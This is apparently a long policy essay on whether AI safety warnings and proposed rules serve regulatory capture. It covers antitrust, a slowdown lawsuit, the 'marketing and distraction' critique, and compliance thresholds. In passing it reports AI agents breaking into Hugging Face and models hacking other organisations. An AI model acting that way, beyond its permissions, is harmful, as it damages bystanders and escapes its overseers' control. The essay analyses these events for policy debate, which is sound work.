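The usual reply is that a company that slows down alone lets its rivals take the lead. Sacks addresses the two leaders together, as "you guys", but each controls only its own speed and faces the same choice as companies A and B in the earlier example. He almost concedes this when he writes that the easiest way to avoid building superintelligence is "for you to agree not to build it". Antitrust law might forbid the two largest competitors from agreeing to withhold a product, but in the same post he tells them to stop pretending that they need that law suspended.

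If Anthropic and OpenAI lawfully slowed down together, the time they could gain would depend on how far behind their competitors were. Alberto thinks the others will struggle to catch up, and if he is right, Sacks's challenge has some force. But Amodei puts the American laboratories only months apart, and the commentator Erick Erickson estimates that Meta's open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. By that estimate, Meta would catch up if the leaders stopped for four months or worked at half speed for eight. Either way, they would delay the frontier by only four months before losing their lead, which is less than the year or two Amodei wants.

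The size of Anthropic's lead matters under its own policy. The law firm Cravath (2026) noted that in February Anthropic had changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public but non-binding safety commitments. The company would no longer promise to unilaterally delay potentially dangerous research if it believed it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One would expect this change from a company that feared being overtaken. But if Sacks is right about the duopoly and the widening lead, Anthropic can't use that exception to avoid slowing down.

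Sacks had said that slowing down would earn the companies goodwill. Anthropic has since partly slowed down, with the six-week training delay and the 14-day wait that Amodei announced in November. But Sacks responded to the November essay by writing that the regulatory capture "could not be more obvious", citing what Anthropic's lobbyists had been asking for.

The last step of the challenge is the weakest. Refusing to slow down alone doesn't show that a company is seeking regulatory capture, because a company would also refuse if it believed in the danger but feared its rivals. Slowing down wouldn't clear the companies of suspicion either, because Sacks says slowing is good business and tells them to stop pretending their motives are "purely altruistic".

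The terms a company sets for slowing down are more revealing. In August Amodei wrote that Anthropic's preferred version of pacing would restrain the best models but not those catching up, which "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs and helps challengers". In September he wrote that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". These statements are hard to reconcile unless the second concerns only the leaders' positions relative to one another. The leaders give up something valuable if challengers may catch up, but if challengers must also slow down once they get close, the leaders keep much of their advantage and Sacks's suspicion looks more reasonable.

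His argument about liability and customers doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argues that Anthropic and OpenAI would owe enormous damages if their products enabled a seriously harmful cyberattack, and that buyers already avoid models that behave unpredictably. He thinks that after the Hugging Face break-in, it makes commercial sense to give up some of a model's power for reliability. This is probably right for everyday failures, since a company whose agent deletes a customer's database is likely to lose that customer.

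Both pressures weaken as the harm grows or falls on other people. Hugging Face was a bystander, and customers have less reason to punish harm to bystanders than harm to themselves. Liability is limited because a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1 per cent risk of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, so its incentive to be careful is only a tenth of what it would be if it bore the whole cost. Liability can therefore replace regulation more easily for moderately expensive cyberattacks than for the catastrophes Amodei describes.

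### The antitrust waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, almost automatically. They judge others by their actual effects on competition, under a "rule of reason". An agreement to develop AI more slowly limits what competitors will sell and when, so it carries obvious legal risk. Amodei acknowledged this in September and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before it began.

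In his Townhall column, Erickson calls this request the strongest evidence for Sacks's case. He argues that Amodei wants the government to take part when rivals discuss their speed because such talks might otherwise break the Sherman Act. He adds that Amodei asked for audits, whose fixed costs weigh most on start-ups, but left out liability, which would cost Anthropic more. Amodei's November proposals partly answer the complaint about liability, since they would leave companies liable for carelessness. Erickson also points to Anthropic's coming share offering and to donors' ties with safety groups. He discloses at the end that Claude, Anthropic's own model, wrote nearly all of the column and concluded that it all looked like a well-orchestrated campaign for regulatory capture. Claude's conclusion is not evidence, because the model has no inside knowledge of why Amodei wrote the essay.

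Asking for a waiver is weaker evidence of protectionism than Erickson thinks. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would need the same legal permission as companies that wanted to form a cartel, and the latter don't usually publish their plans in essays. The scope of the waiver matters more. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. That is a much larger request than permission for certain conversations, and it fits the protectionism account better.

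Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that asked for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, saying the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The combination is less suspicious if companies need the exemption only until a law sets the pace of AI development for all of them.

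Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects the views of other current and former officials, who mostly think that existing law already permits real safety work. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. The article cites a 2014 policy statement in which the department and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks. Reports of a model's vulnerabilities resemble that information, but release dates, training investment and the pace of development are much closer to the commercial plans that competitors aren't supposed to discuss.

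On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying users across the country. They say the companies agreed to slow down, largely through the public statements of September 12, and that this makes subscriptions less valuable. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs accept the need to slow AI for safety but call Amodei's plan a "shortcut" that "substitutes collective restraint for individual accountability". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety.

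The plaintiffs will have to show that there was an agreement, and it isn't obvious that executives who praise one another's ideas in public on the same day have made one. The plaintiffs also cite the July letter from AI employees, but it asked for government support, and American courts generally allow competitors to lobby together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

The case is still at an early stage. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, and the plaintiffs opposed both moves in October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026), published on November 16, reports that the judge has refused to let the company separate. The ruling does not decide whether anyone broke the law.

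Legal uncertainty is harmful even if no court finds against the companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny might deter companies from testing models jointly, sharing information or pooling resources, even when this would plainly do good. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks the companies already have more legal freedom to cooperate in these ways than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests.

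In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether an agreement between AI companies to slow down for safety reasons deserved special protection. Most of those quoted in its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help, such as a letter stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. The Chamber did not name them or give a count. One respondent pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

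Another source cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had forbidden its members to bid against one another on price, arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous, and the Court rejected that defence. If the same reasoning applies to AI, companies can't justify an agreement to slow down by saying that it prevents disasters, because courts applying the rule of reason consider only effects on competition.

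A third respondent opposed an exemption and wanted the government to regulate AI before it does harm, arguing that the major developers had shown that their own incentives would not keep people safe. Someone can therefore reject such an exemption as a licence for a cartel and still support strict regulation.

### Versions that do not need bad faith

Ng's claim that companies create fear and Sacks's claim that Anthropic has a strategy "based on fear-mongering" both require bad faith. Several other versions of the argument could still be true even if every executive were sincere.

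The defence of start-ups and open-weight models is the most common of these. In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), the consultant Eric Miller asks readers to imagine that the makers of new drugs had designed an approval process so expensive that cheap generics never reached the market. He plainly distrusts Amodei, but he offers his analysis "regardless of Amodei's specific motivations". If only rich companies can afford independent tests, small ones will leave the market and their customers will have to buy from companies like Anthropic.

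Amodei disputes that open-weight models do much to spread power. He thinks AI tends to concentrate power with or without regulation, because the best results go to whoever has the most computing power. In his view, publishing a model's parameters mostly shifts power towards the owners of chips. That may be true of the very best models, but a small company that can download a good model for free is still less dependent on Anthropic. A developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, which makes such models a lasting check on the leading companies but also makes a dangerous release much harder to reverse.

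Other critics distrust federal power. A Federalist Society blog post on President Biden's 2023 order cited LeCun in warning that a few very large companies might end up controlling AI. The post harshly criticises greedy executives, but its argument doesn't depend on their greed. An agency that decides who may sell a product can favour established companies by accident, for instance because it knows and consults them.

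People who distrust regulators don't all agree on antitrust policy. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market group, asked for safe harbours, defined kinds of conduct that the authorities promise not to challenge, so that companies could cooperate on AI safety themselves. In April, Andreessen's firm, a16z (2026), asked the authorities to remain highly suspicious of rivals that share their plans for innovation. The institute sees cooperation between large companies as an alternative to government control, while a16z sees it as a possible threat to competition.

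People can fear that regulation will let China win without assuming bad faith or any gain for the leading companies. This fear is hard to reconcile with the protectionism account, because it depends on the rules holding back America's best companies, while the protectionism account depends on the rules helping them. Both can be right only if the rules slow the leaders down but slow their American competitors even more.

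Chinese state media make a version of this argument in which regulation protects the United States. *Global Times* accused Amodei of wanting to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as Alberto quoted it, and *China Daily* compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. These critics don't need to allege a hidden motive, because Amodei says openly that he wants to restrict China's access to chips and keep America ahead.

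Karpf would object even if Amodei's concern were genuine. He points out that Anthropic is winning the race and has boasted of a potential market worth $30 trillion, and he doesn't think an industry in that position should police itself. Sacks uses the same conflict of interest to argue against a new regulator, but Karpf uses it to argue that the companies shouldn't decide how fast to develop AI.

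## The case that talk of catastrophe is marketing and a distraction

Karpf is one of many critics who distrust the companies as much as Sacks does but want stricter regulation. Most of them are on the left or study how AI affects workers and the public. They make three claims, often together: that warnings of catastrophe advertise the product's power, that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes, and that they let companies choose which rules they face. Each claim can be true without the others. For example, talk of extinction might take up a Senate hearing that should have been about electricity bills without helping companies sell subscriptions.

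### From "stochastic parrots" to "doom trolling"

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper whose title describes language models as stringing words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, criticized the letter in a statement on the website of DAIR (2023), the research institute Gebru founded. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but objected to the "fearmongering and AI hype" around them. They said the signatories had ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data, the flood of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*)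 that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have".

Their best argument concerns blame. Describing a chatbot as a powerful digital mind makes it seem responsible for what it does, although a company designed it and sells it. The four therefore wanted rules requiring the builders to disclose their training data and model designs and to answer for what their products put out. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* takes up this argument, calling superintelligence the ultimate "accountability sink" because talk about what AI might decide to do draws attention away from what its makers are choosing to do now.

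In June 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport coined the term "doom trolling" in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*. He used it for AI companies' habit of solemnly describing the harm their models will do while acting helpless to prevent it. His main example was a report in which Anthropic worried about losing control of self-improving AI. The company favoured slowing down if possible, but suggested it had no choice but to continue while less cautious developers pressed on. Newport asks readers to imagine Ford announcing that its trucks might soon burst into flames and that it could not prevent it.

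Newport sees only two possibilities, and he calls both monstrous. Either the companies believe their warnings, in which case they should stop at once and use all their resources to make their rivals stop, or they don't, and they are frightening millions of people to enrich a few shareholders. Companies A and B in the earlier example believed in the danger but had a reason to keep racing. Newport rejects that excuse because someone else's willingness to do wrong doesn't give you the right to do it. He may be right about the ethics, but his argument doesn't settle whether the danger is real, because a company can behave monstrously and still be telling the truth.

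On that question Newport relies on his own expertise. His *Dear AI Companies* assures readers that developers can build revolutionary products on generative AI without fear of existential harm. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the following month. By late September Anthropic, Meta and Google had also admitted that their models had hacked other organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. None of these incidents came close to ending civilisation, but they are a little like the first few trucks catching fire. They make the warning look less like a stunt and the decision to keep selling look worse.

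Newport wants the government to make its voluntary risk assessments of new models compulsory, to test the claims of any company that boasts about how destructive its products are. His proposal is surprisingly similar to what Amodei was requesting that month.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticised language models as unreliable, mostly blames campaigners outside the companies, though he thinks they mostly meant well. He argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that they gave AI companies "essentially free publicity" and made them far more powerful than they deserved to be by proclaiming that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at most mental work, was only a few years off. He says they also helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. Marcus thinks this partly explains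 why Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was so aggressive when Amodei resisted the use of Anthropic's models for mass surveillance and fully autonomous drones.

This version of the argument does not depend on anyone acting in bad faith, and Marcus wants much more work on AI safety. But some of his evidence is out of date. In a passage he drafted in summer 2025, he was "hard-pressed" to name any domain in which language models truly acted without human intervention. A year later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face acted without it.

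### Whether warnings sell AI

Saying that a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, without naming any of its features. Conservatives make this point too. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders' War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) accuses Sanders of falling for this kind of marketing. Newport suggests that the companies may be trying to impress investors before selling shares, or to recruit engineers from a culture where such fears are widespread. Even if the warnings appeal to investors or engineers, they may repel the public.

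Anthropic is the best example for the marketing claim. In April it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software bugs. Newport observes that the decision also bolstered the company's brand. On November 19, after months of warnings from Amodei, Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. It was worth $2 trillion on its first day of trading and has since settled at around $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

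The warnings didn't scare investors away, but that doesn't mean the warnings attracted them. Investors had other reasons to back Anthropic, including two profitable quarters in a row and, in Karpf's words, "beating OpenAI at its own game". Share prices have also fallen at times of alarm. Lennard concedes that AI stocks dropped during September's warnings, and UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price of $83 in the week before Amodei announced the training delay.

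Showing that warnings raise valuations would require comparing a company's share price just after a warning with the prices of similar companies that gave none, on days without other important news. To test the effect on sales, researchers could describe the same product to corporate buyers with and without a warning and ask what they would pay. Internal emails disclosed in a lawsuit might show what executives intended. Newport and Marcus offer no such evidence and rely on the mechanism being plausible.

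The industry's complaints about public hostility suggest that warnings are poor advertising to the public. Futurism collected several in May 2026. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had called the backlash "extremely hurtful" and blamed "doomers". Altman found the public's embrace of AI "surprisingly slow", and executives at several leading laboratories told Axios that the negative opinions surprised them. Executives who had set out to frighten people would presumably have known why people were frightened. A Georgetown computer scientist argued in Ara (2026) that the way Altman and Amodei talk worsens the public mood.

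This evidence is limited because Huang was complaining about other people's warnings, and because a company that depends on investors and business customers can be unpopular for a while without serious harm.

Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, denied that the fear was a "marketing stunt". In posts quoted by The Washington Times (2026), he said that many executives and senior researchers express fear in private but soften their language in the press. People using fear as advertising would do the opposite. Outsiders can't check those private conversations, but they can see that Anthropic has postponed training a model and paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei says these measures caused "costly delays", which would be a large sacrifice to make for publicity. However, Karpf had complained in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public",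 and Anthropic announced the measures eleven days after its shares began trading.

### Whether warnings distract the public

Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about distraction directly. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from 2024 with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

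One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI's existential dangers. Another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone. In the first experiment, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the second, they rated how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. In the third, they rated all three.

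If warnings distract people, those who read about existential dangers should rate immediate harms lower than the control group does. The differences were:

| Rating of immediate harms | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood (scale of 1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact (scale of 1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 supports the distraction account. Hoes and Gilardi tested dozens of hypotheses, so they corrected for those that would appear true by chance. After the correction, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It also did not recur in the third experiment, whose results make a fall of more than about 0.2 of a point unlikely. Of the increases, only the one of 0.18 remained significant. The headlines did raise ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 and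 0.25 on the five-point scale, but participants still thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms, and more likely to cause them.

This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses, but the paper's title is slightly too strong. Hoes and Gilardi conclude only that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction. Ratings are also an imperfect measure, because people can rate every danger highly even though their time is limited. And the participants saw five headlines once, while the critics are complaining about years of publicity.

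Lennard finds the timing of September's warnings suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. Earlier warnings had not diverted the public from data centres, if that was the companies' aim. Fortune (2026) reported that opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March, nearly three years after executives had signed the statement on extinction. Around the time Coxon resigned, a survey found that 77 per cent of respondents were worried about rising electricity rates.

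### Legislators and funders

The experiments did not test policymakers and funders, whose distraction would matter most. A legislative committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation can't spend the same money on both extinction research and research into biased software. To test for distraction among these groups, researchers would have to count hearings, bills, grants and agency staff, and estimate how many would have been devoted to present harms if nobody had talked about catastrophe.

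In *The AI distraction machine*, Mulgan (2026) says that the dominant companies deliberately distract by promoting interesting but ineffective initiatives, such as university ethics centres or work on model safety, nearly always as an alternative to legislation. His main example is the British government's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, which launched what is now the AI Security Institute. In *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, Leigh Phillips (2026) cites the same institute as a public body that takes the danger seriously, and mentions that it has shifted from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. A critic could fairly call that shift an example of distraction, at least if no other agency took over the ethical work.

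Bernie Sanders doesn't fit well with the claim that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. In December 2025 he became the first member of Congress to demand a moratorium on new data centres, and he published an article on the dangers of AI, including a superintelligence that might replace humans in control. Muldowney (2025) attacked the article in *Bernie Sanders Falls for Mathy-Maths and Doomer Gloom*. Marx (2026), in *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, accuses Sanders of responding to narratives that the industry uses to exaggerate its products, and prefers Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who listens to experts and victims of deepfakes. But Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced the data centre bill together. LPE Project noted that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known person warning of extinction by AI, also supports a moratorium. Fear of superintelligence hasn't distracted either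 man from data centres, and it gives both another reason to oppose them.

Marx also says that chatbots are not an economic or social revolution and that the real risks of AI are not existential. His article appeared on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done.

### Who chooses the rules

People who fear losing control of AI ask for tests of whether humans can control it. Such tests don't help an artist whose work a company took for training, or the content moderators with post-traumatic stress whom Gebru and her colleagues mention. A company can therefore sincerely support strict rules about catastrophe and still avoid rules on other matters that would cost it more.

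Karpf makes a similar accusation against Amodei, who he says consistently calls for regulation, but only of a kind that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring everyone to adopt the testing and audits it already has. He is especially scornful of the plan to embed outside evaluators in AI companies. If the evaluators earn as much as Anthropic's staff, he argues, the money will come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic. If they earn a fifth as much, he expects them to eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accountancy firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He prefers a suggestion from Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, that the commission could enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for the harm their products cause.

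Amodei's November proposals partly answer this criticism, because he invites the fifty states to add stricter rules, and a company that wanted to choose all its own rules would be unlikely to do that. But Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators is still a good one.

Companies also can't control what other people do with their warnings. The bill to ban superintelligence that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Casar stressed the bill targets AI that improves itself. The sponsors are therefore using a danger Amodei himself warns about to justify much stricter rules than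 he wants. Even The Contrarian, which regards the warnings as convenient for the companies, welcomes that more lawmakers are seriously discussing regulation.

### Regulating present and future harms together

Several people on the left reject the choice between present harms and future dangers. In a Senate speech on December 2, reported in Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026), Sanders warned of human extinction, lost jobs, invaded privacy, and damage to children and democracy. Phillips, writing in the socialist magazine Jacobin, accepts that much talk about AI is hype, but takes the moral of "The Boy Who Cried Wolf" to be that wolves exist and false alarms make people slow to respond to them. Phillips also lists people with no obvious reason to advertise AI, such as Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of the danger to banks' systems.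 The journalist Garrison Lovely has argued for taking both kinds of risk seriously, in Jacobin and in Current Affairs' *What Harms Will AI Cause, and What Can We Do About Them?*. In the Current Affairs article, he also argued that companies can't be left to regulate themselves.

They are still in a minority, if Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* is right that most of the left dismisses AI as a machine for guessing words. But some of the rules that the dismissive critics want would help with both problems. Disclosing training data, as Gebru and her colleagues demanded in 2023, would help artists find out whether a company had used their work and help outside researchers investigate why a model behaves dangerously. Other measures compete for resources. An agency with ten investigators would have to divide them between deepfakes and self-improving AI, so legislators who want all ten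 on each would have to pay for more.

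## Whether the proposed rules would favour the leading companies

A rule's effect on competition depends on its terms and on which companies it covers, regardless of what its supporters hope to gain. People who expect regulation to help large companies usually reason that much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A safety plan, an outside auditor and an employee to deal with the regulator cost about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million.

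Suppose compliance costs every company $5 million a year, and then suppose that legislators exempt companies with annual revenue below $500 million:

| Company | Annual revenue | Cost without a threshold | Cost with the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | $10 million | 50% of revenue | Nothing |
| Medium | $400 million | 1.25% of revenue | Nothing |
| Large | $20 billion | 0.025% of revenue | 0.025% of revenue |

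Without the threshold, the small company would probably close, while the large one would hardly notice the expense and might even gain from losing a competitor. With the threshold, only the large company pays, but spending 0.025 per cent of its revenue on paperwork wouldn't slow it enough for a rival to overtake it. A threshold can easily spare small companies the expense of a rule, but it doesn't make a cheap rule a serious burden on large ones.

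### What thresholds do not cure

A growing company still has to cross the revenue threshold. If the medium company's revenue rises by 30 per cent to $520 million, it must pay the full $5 million compliance cost, which is about 1 per cent of its revenue and nearly forty times the large company's share. Hardly anyone would give up $120 million of sales to save $5 million, but if compliance cost $50 million, the owners might seriously consider selling to a larger rival. Legislators can reduce this problem by phasing the duties in.

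A threshold based on computing power protects newcomers less than one based on revenue, because a start-up can raise money and train a frontier model before it has any revenue. In June, Amodei proposed a computing threshold for mandatory testing. If the tests took 90 days, an established company would keep selling its previous model, but a start-up spending $20 million a month would use up $60 million of its investors' money before its first sale. A revenue threshold would spare the start-up this wait, but would also let it release a dangerous model without a test.

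Computing power also gets cheaper. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) recounts that critics expected this limit to catch more and more ordinary models as prices fell. Legislators responded by limiting the bill to models whose computing had also cost at least $100 million.

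Many small companies start from an open-weight model that a richer company has published instead of training a large model themselves. A rule that discouraged publishing such models would therefore hurt small companies even if it exempted them. A Senate bill from 2025 might discourage publication. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would forbid a developer to deploy a covered model, or release it as open source, without complying with a federal evaluation programme. Any regulator with power to block releases would also have reason to be stricter with open-weight models, since it could not undo a release it had wrongly approved.

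Companies that modify someone else's model face a different uncertainty. New York's RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A start-up that retrains an open-weight model is a harder case. California's SB 53 adds the computing power used for later modifications to that used for a model's original training, so a retrained frontier model could itself be a frontier model. But the statute defines a developer by the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which probably excludes a start-up that did only the retraining. The European Commission's guidelines are clearer, generally treating a company that modifies a model as its provider only if the modification takes more than a third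 of the computing power used for the original training.

### What the rules and bills require

Congress has passed none of the federal bills, and September's voluntary White House accord relies largely on internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the Californian statute. The main federal bill is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the very different kind of threshold in the bill to ban superintelligence.

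| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | More than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million of computing | Safety plan, outside audits, reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or $500 million of damage | None, because of the veto |
| SB 53, California (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All: basic facts about each new model, incident reports. Large: safety framework, risk assessments | Large: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and probably Meta |
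| RAISE Act, New York (from January 2027) | Same as SB 53 | Similar, with faster incident reports | Probably the same |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (since August 2025) | No size limit for basic duties; extra duties normally above 10²⁵ operations | All: documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data. Above the line: testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Most developers that offer such models in the EU; above the line, the leading American laboratories and probably France's Mistral |
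| FRONTIER Act (House bill, July 2026) | More than 10²⁶ operations; large tier at $50 million revenue and $1 billion AI spending over three years; very large tier at $5 billion and $10 billion | All: report on each model, incident reports. Large: safety framework, annual audit. Very large: continuous review by a licensed verifier | Would probably put the companies listed for SB 53 in the top tier |
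| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (September 2026) | Capabilities such as speeding up AI research or resisting shutdown | No release of superintelligence; pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Would reach the most advanced developers first |

The heavier American duties apply to very few companies. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) named Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind as companies above the $500 million threshold in an earlier draft of the federal bill. These are mostly the companies that critics expect regulation to protect. The European law also covers smaller companies, because its basic duties have no revenue threshold. However, it exempts developers of open-source models below its higher threshold from much of the documentation.

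American legislators have tended to move the heaviest duties towards the largest companies. The June draft would have required all developers above $500 million to undergo an audit by a licensed auditor every six months, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. By July, the sponsors had decided to require licensed verifiers only for the very large tier and an ordinary annual audit for other large developers. They made one change in the other direction, removing the draft's exemption from even the lightest duties for developers with revenue of $50 million or less.

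New York also narrowed its law. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, a 2026 amendment replaced the original test for large developers, which was based on their computing, with California's revenue threshold, and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. A revenue threshold helps start-ups, but it also exempts a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing.

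The state disclosure laws cost so little to comply with that they can't do much to protect any company from competition. Bullock (2026) says in *Congress Should Do Something* that SB 53 imposes very few obligations, and that xAI complies with a bare-bones document describing its precautions in general terms. Any company able to train a frontier model can afford to write such a document.

Fines may matter more than the duties. The FRONTIER Act sets most civil penalties at up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a year could cost $365 million. In the earlier example, that is less than 2 per cent of the large company's revenue but 70 per cent of the medium company's after it has grown past the threshold. The EU can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine therefore rises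 with a large company's turnover, but €15 million is still severe for a small company.

The FRONTIER Act lets the regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. This protects smaller companies from being brought under the stricter rules by the regulator, but it also prevents officials from extending those rules to a small developer that finds a cheap way to make a dangerous model. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

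### Evidence from data protection and airlines

The best-studied comparison is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked which outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics companies, more than 27,000 popular websites used. A week after the law took effect, their use of suppliers for visitors from the EU had fallen by 15 per cent. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 per cent, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both overall changes had disappeared by the end of 2018, but the law's effect persisted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

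Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They estimated that the GDPR led about a third of apps to leave and halved the number of new ones. Other changes in the store may account for part of these effects, and a count of apps doesn't show whether the leading companies gained.

The GDPR is a poor guide to SB 53. It applies to a one-person app business as well as to Google, with only limited exemptions for small organisations, whereas SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The GDPR is more like laws on the uses of AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss one such bill, HB 1709, which failed in Texas. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments from many businesses using AI in decisions about jobs, loans or insurance. They argue that it might have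 covered an employer that merely advertised a vacancy on social media. Such a law can hurt an AI start-up by deterring its customers, even if the start-up itself has little paperwork.

The study of websites also suggests how an exemption could fail. Websites may drop small suppliers because they trust large ones to obey the law. Corporate buyers of AI might similarly treat a federal audit as a seal of approval, which an exempt start-up wouldn't have. The start-up could then either pay for an audit that the law didn't require or lose the sale. This may be part of why start-ups dispute that revenue exemptions spare them, as Frazier (2026) reports in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*. Frazier gives no figures for the cost, and nobody has yet shown that buyers of AI behave this way.

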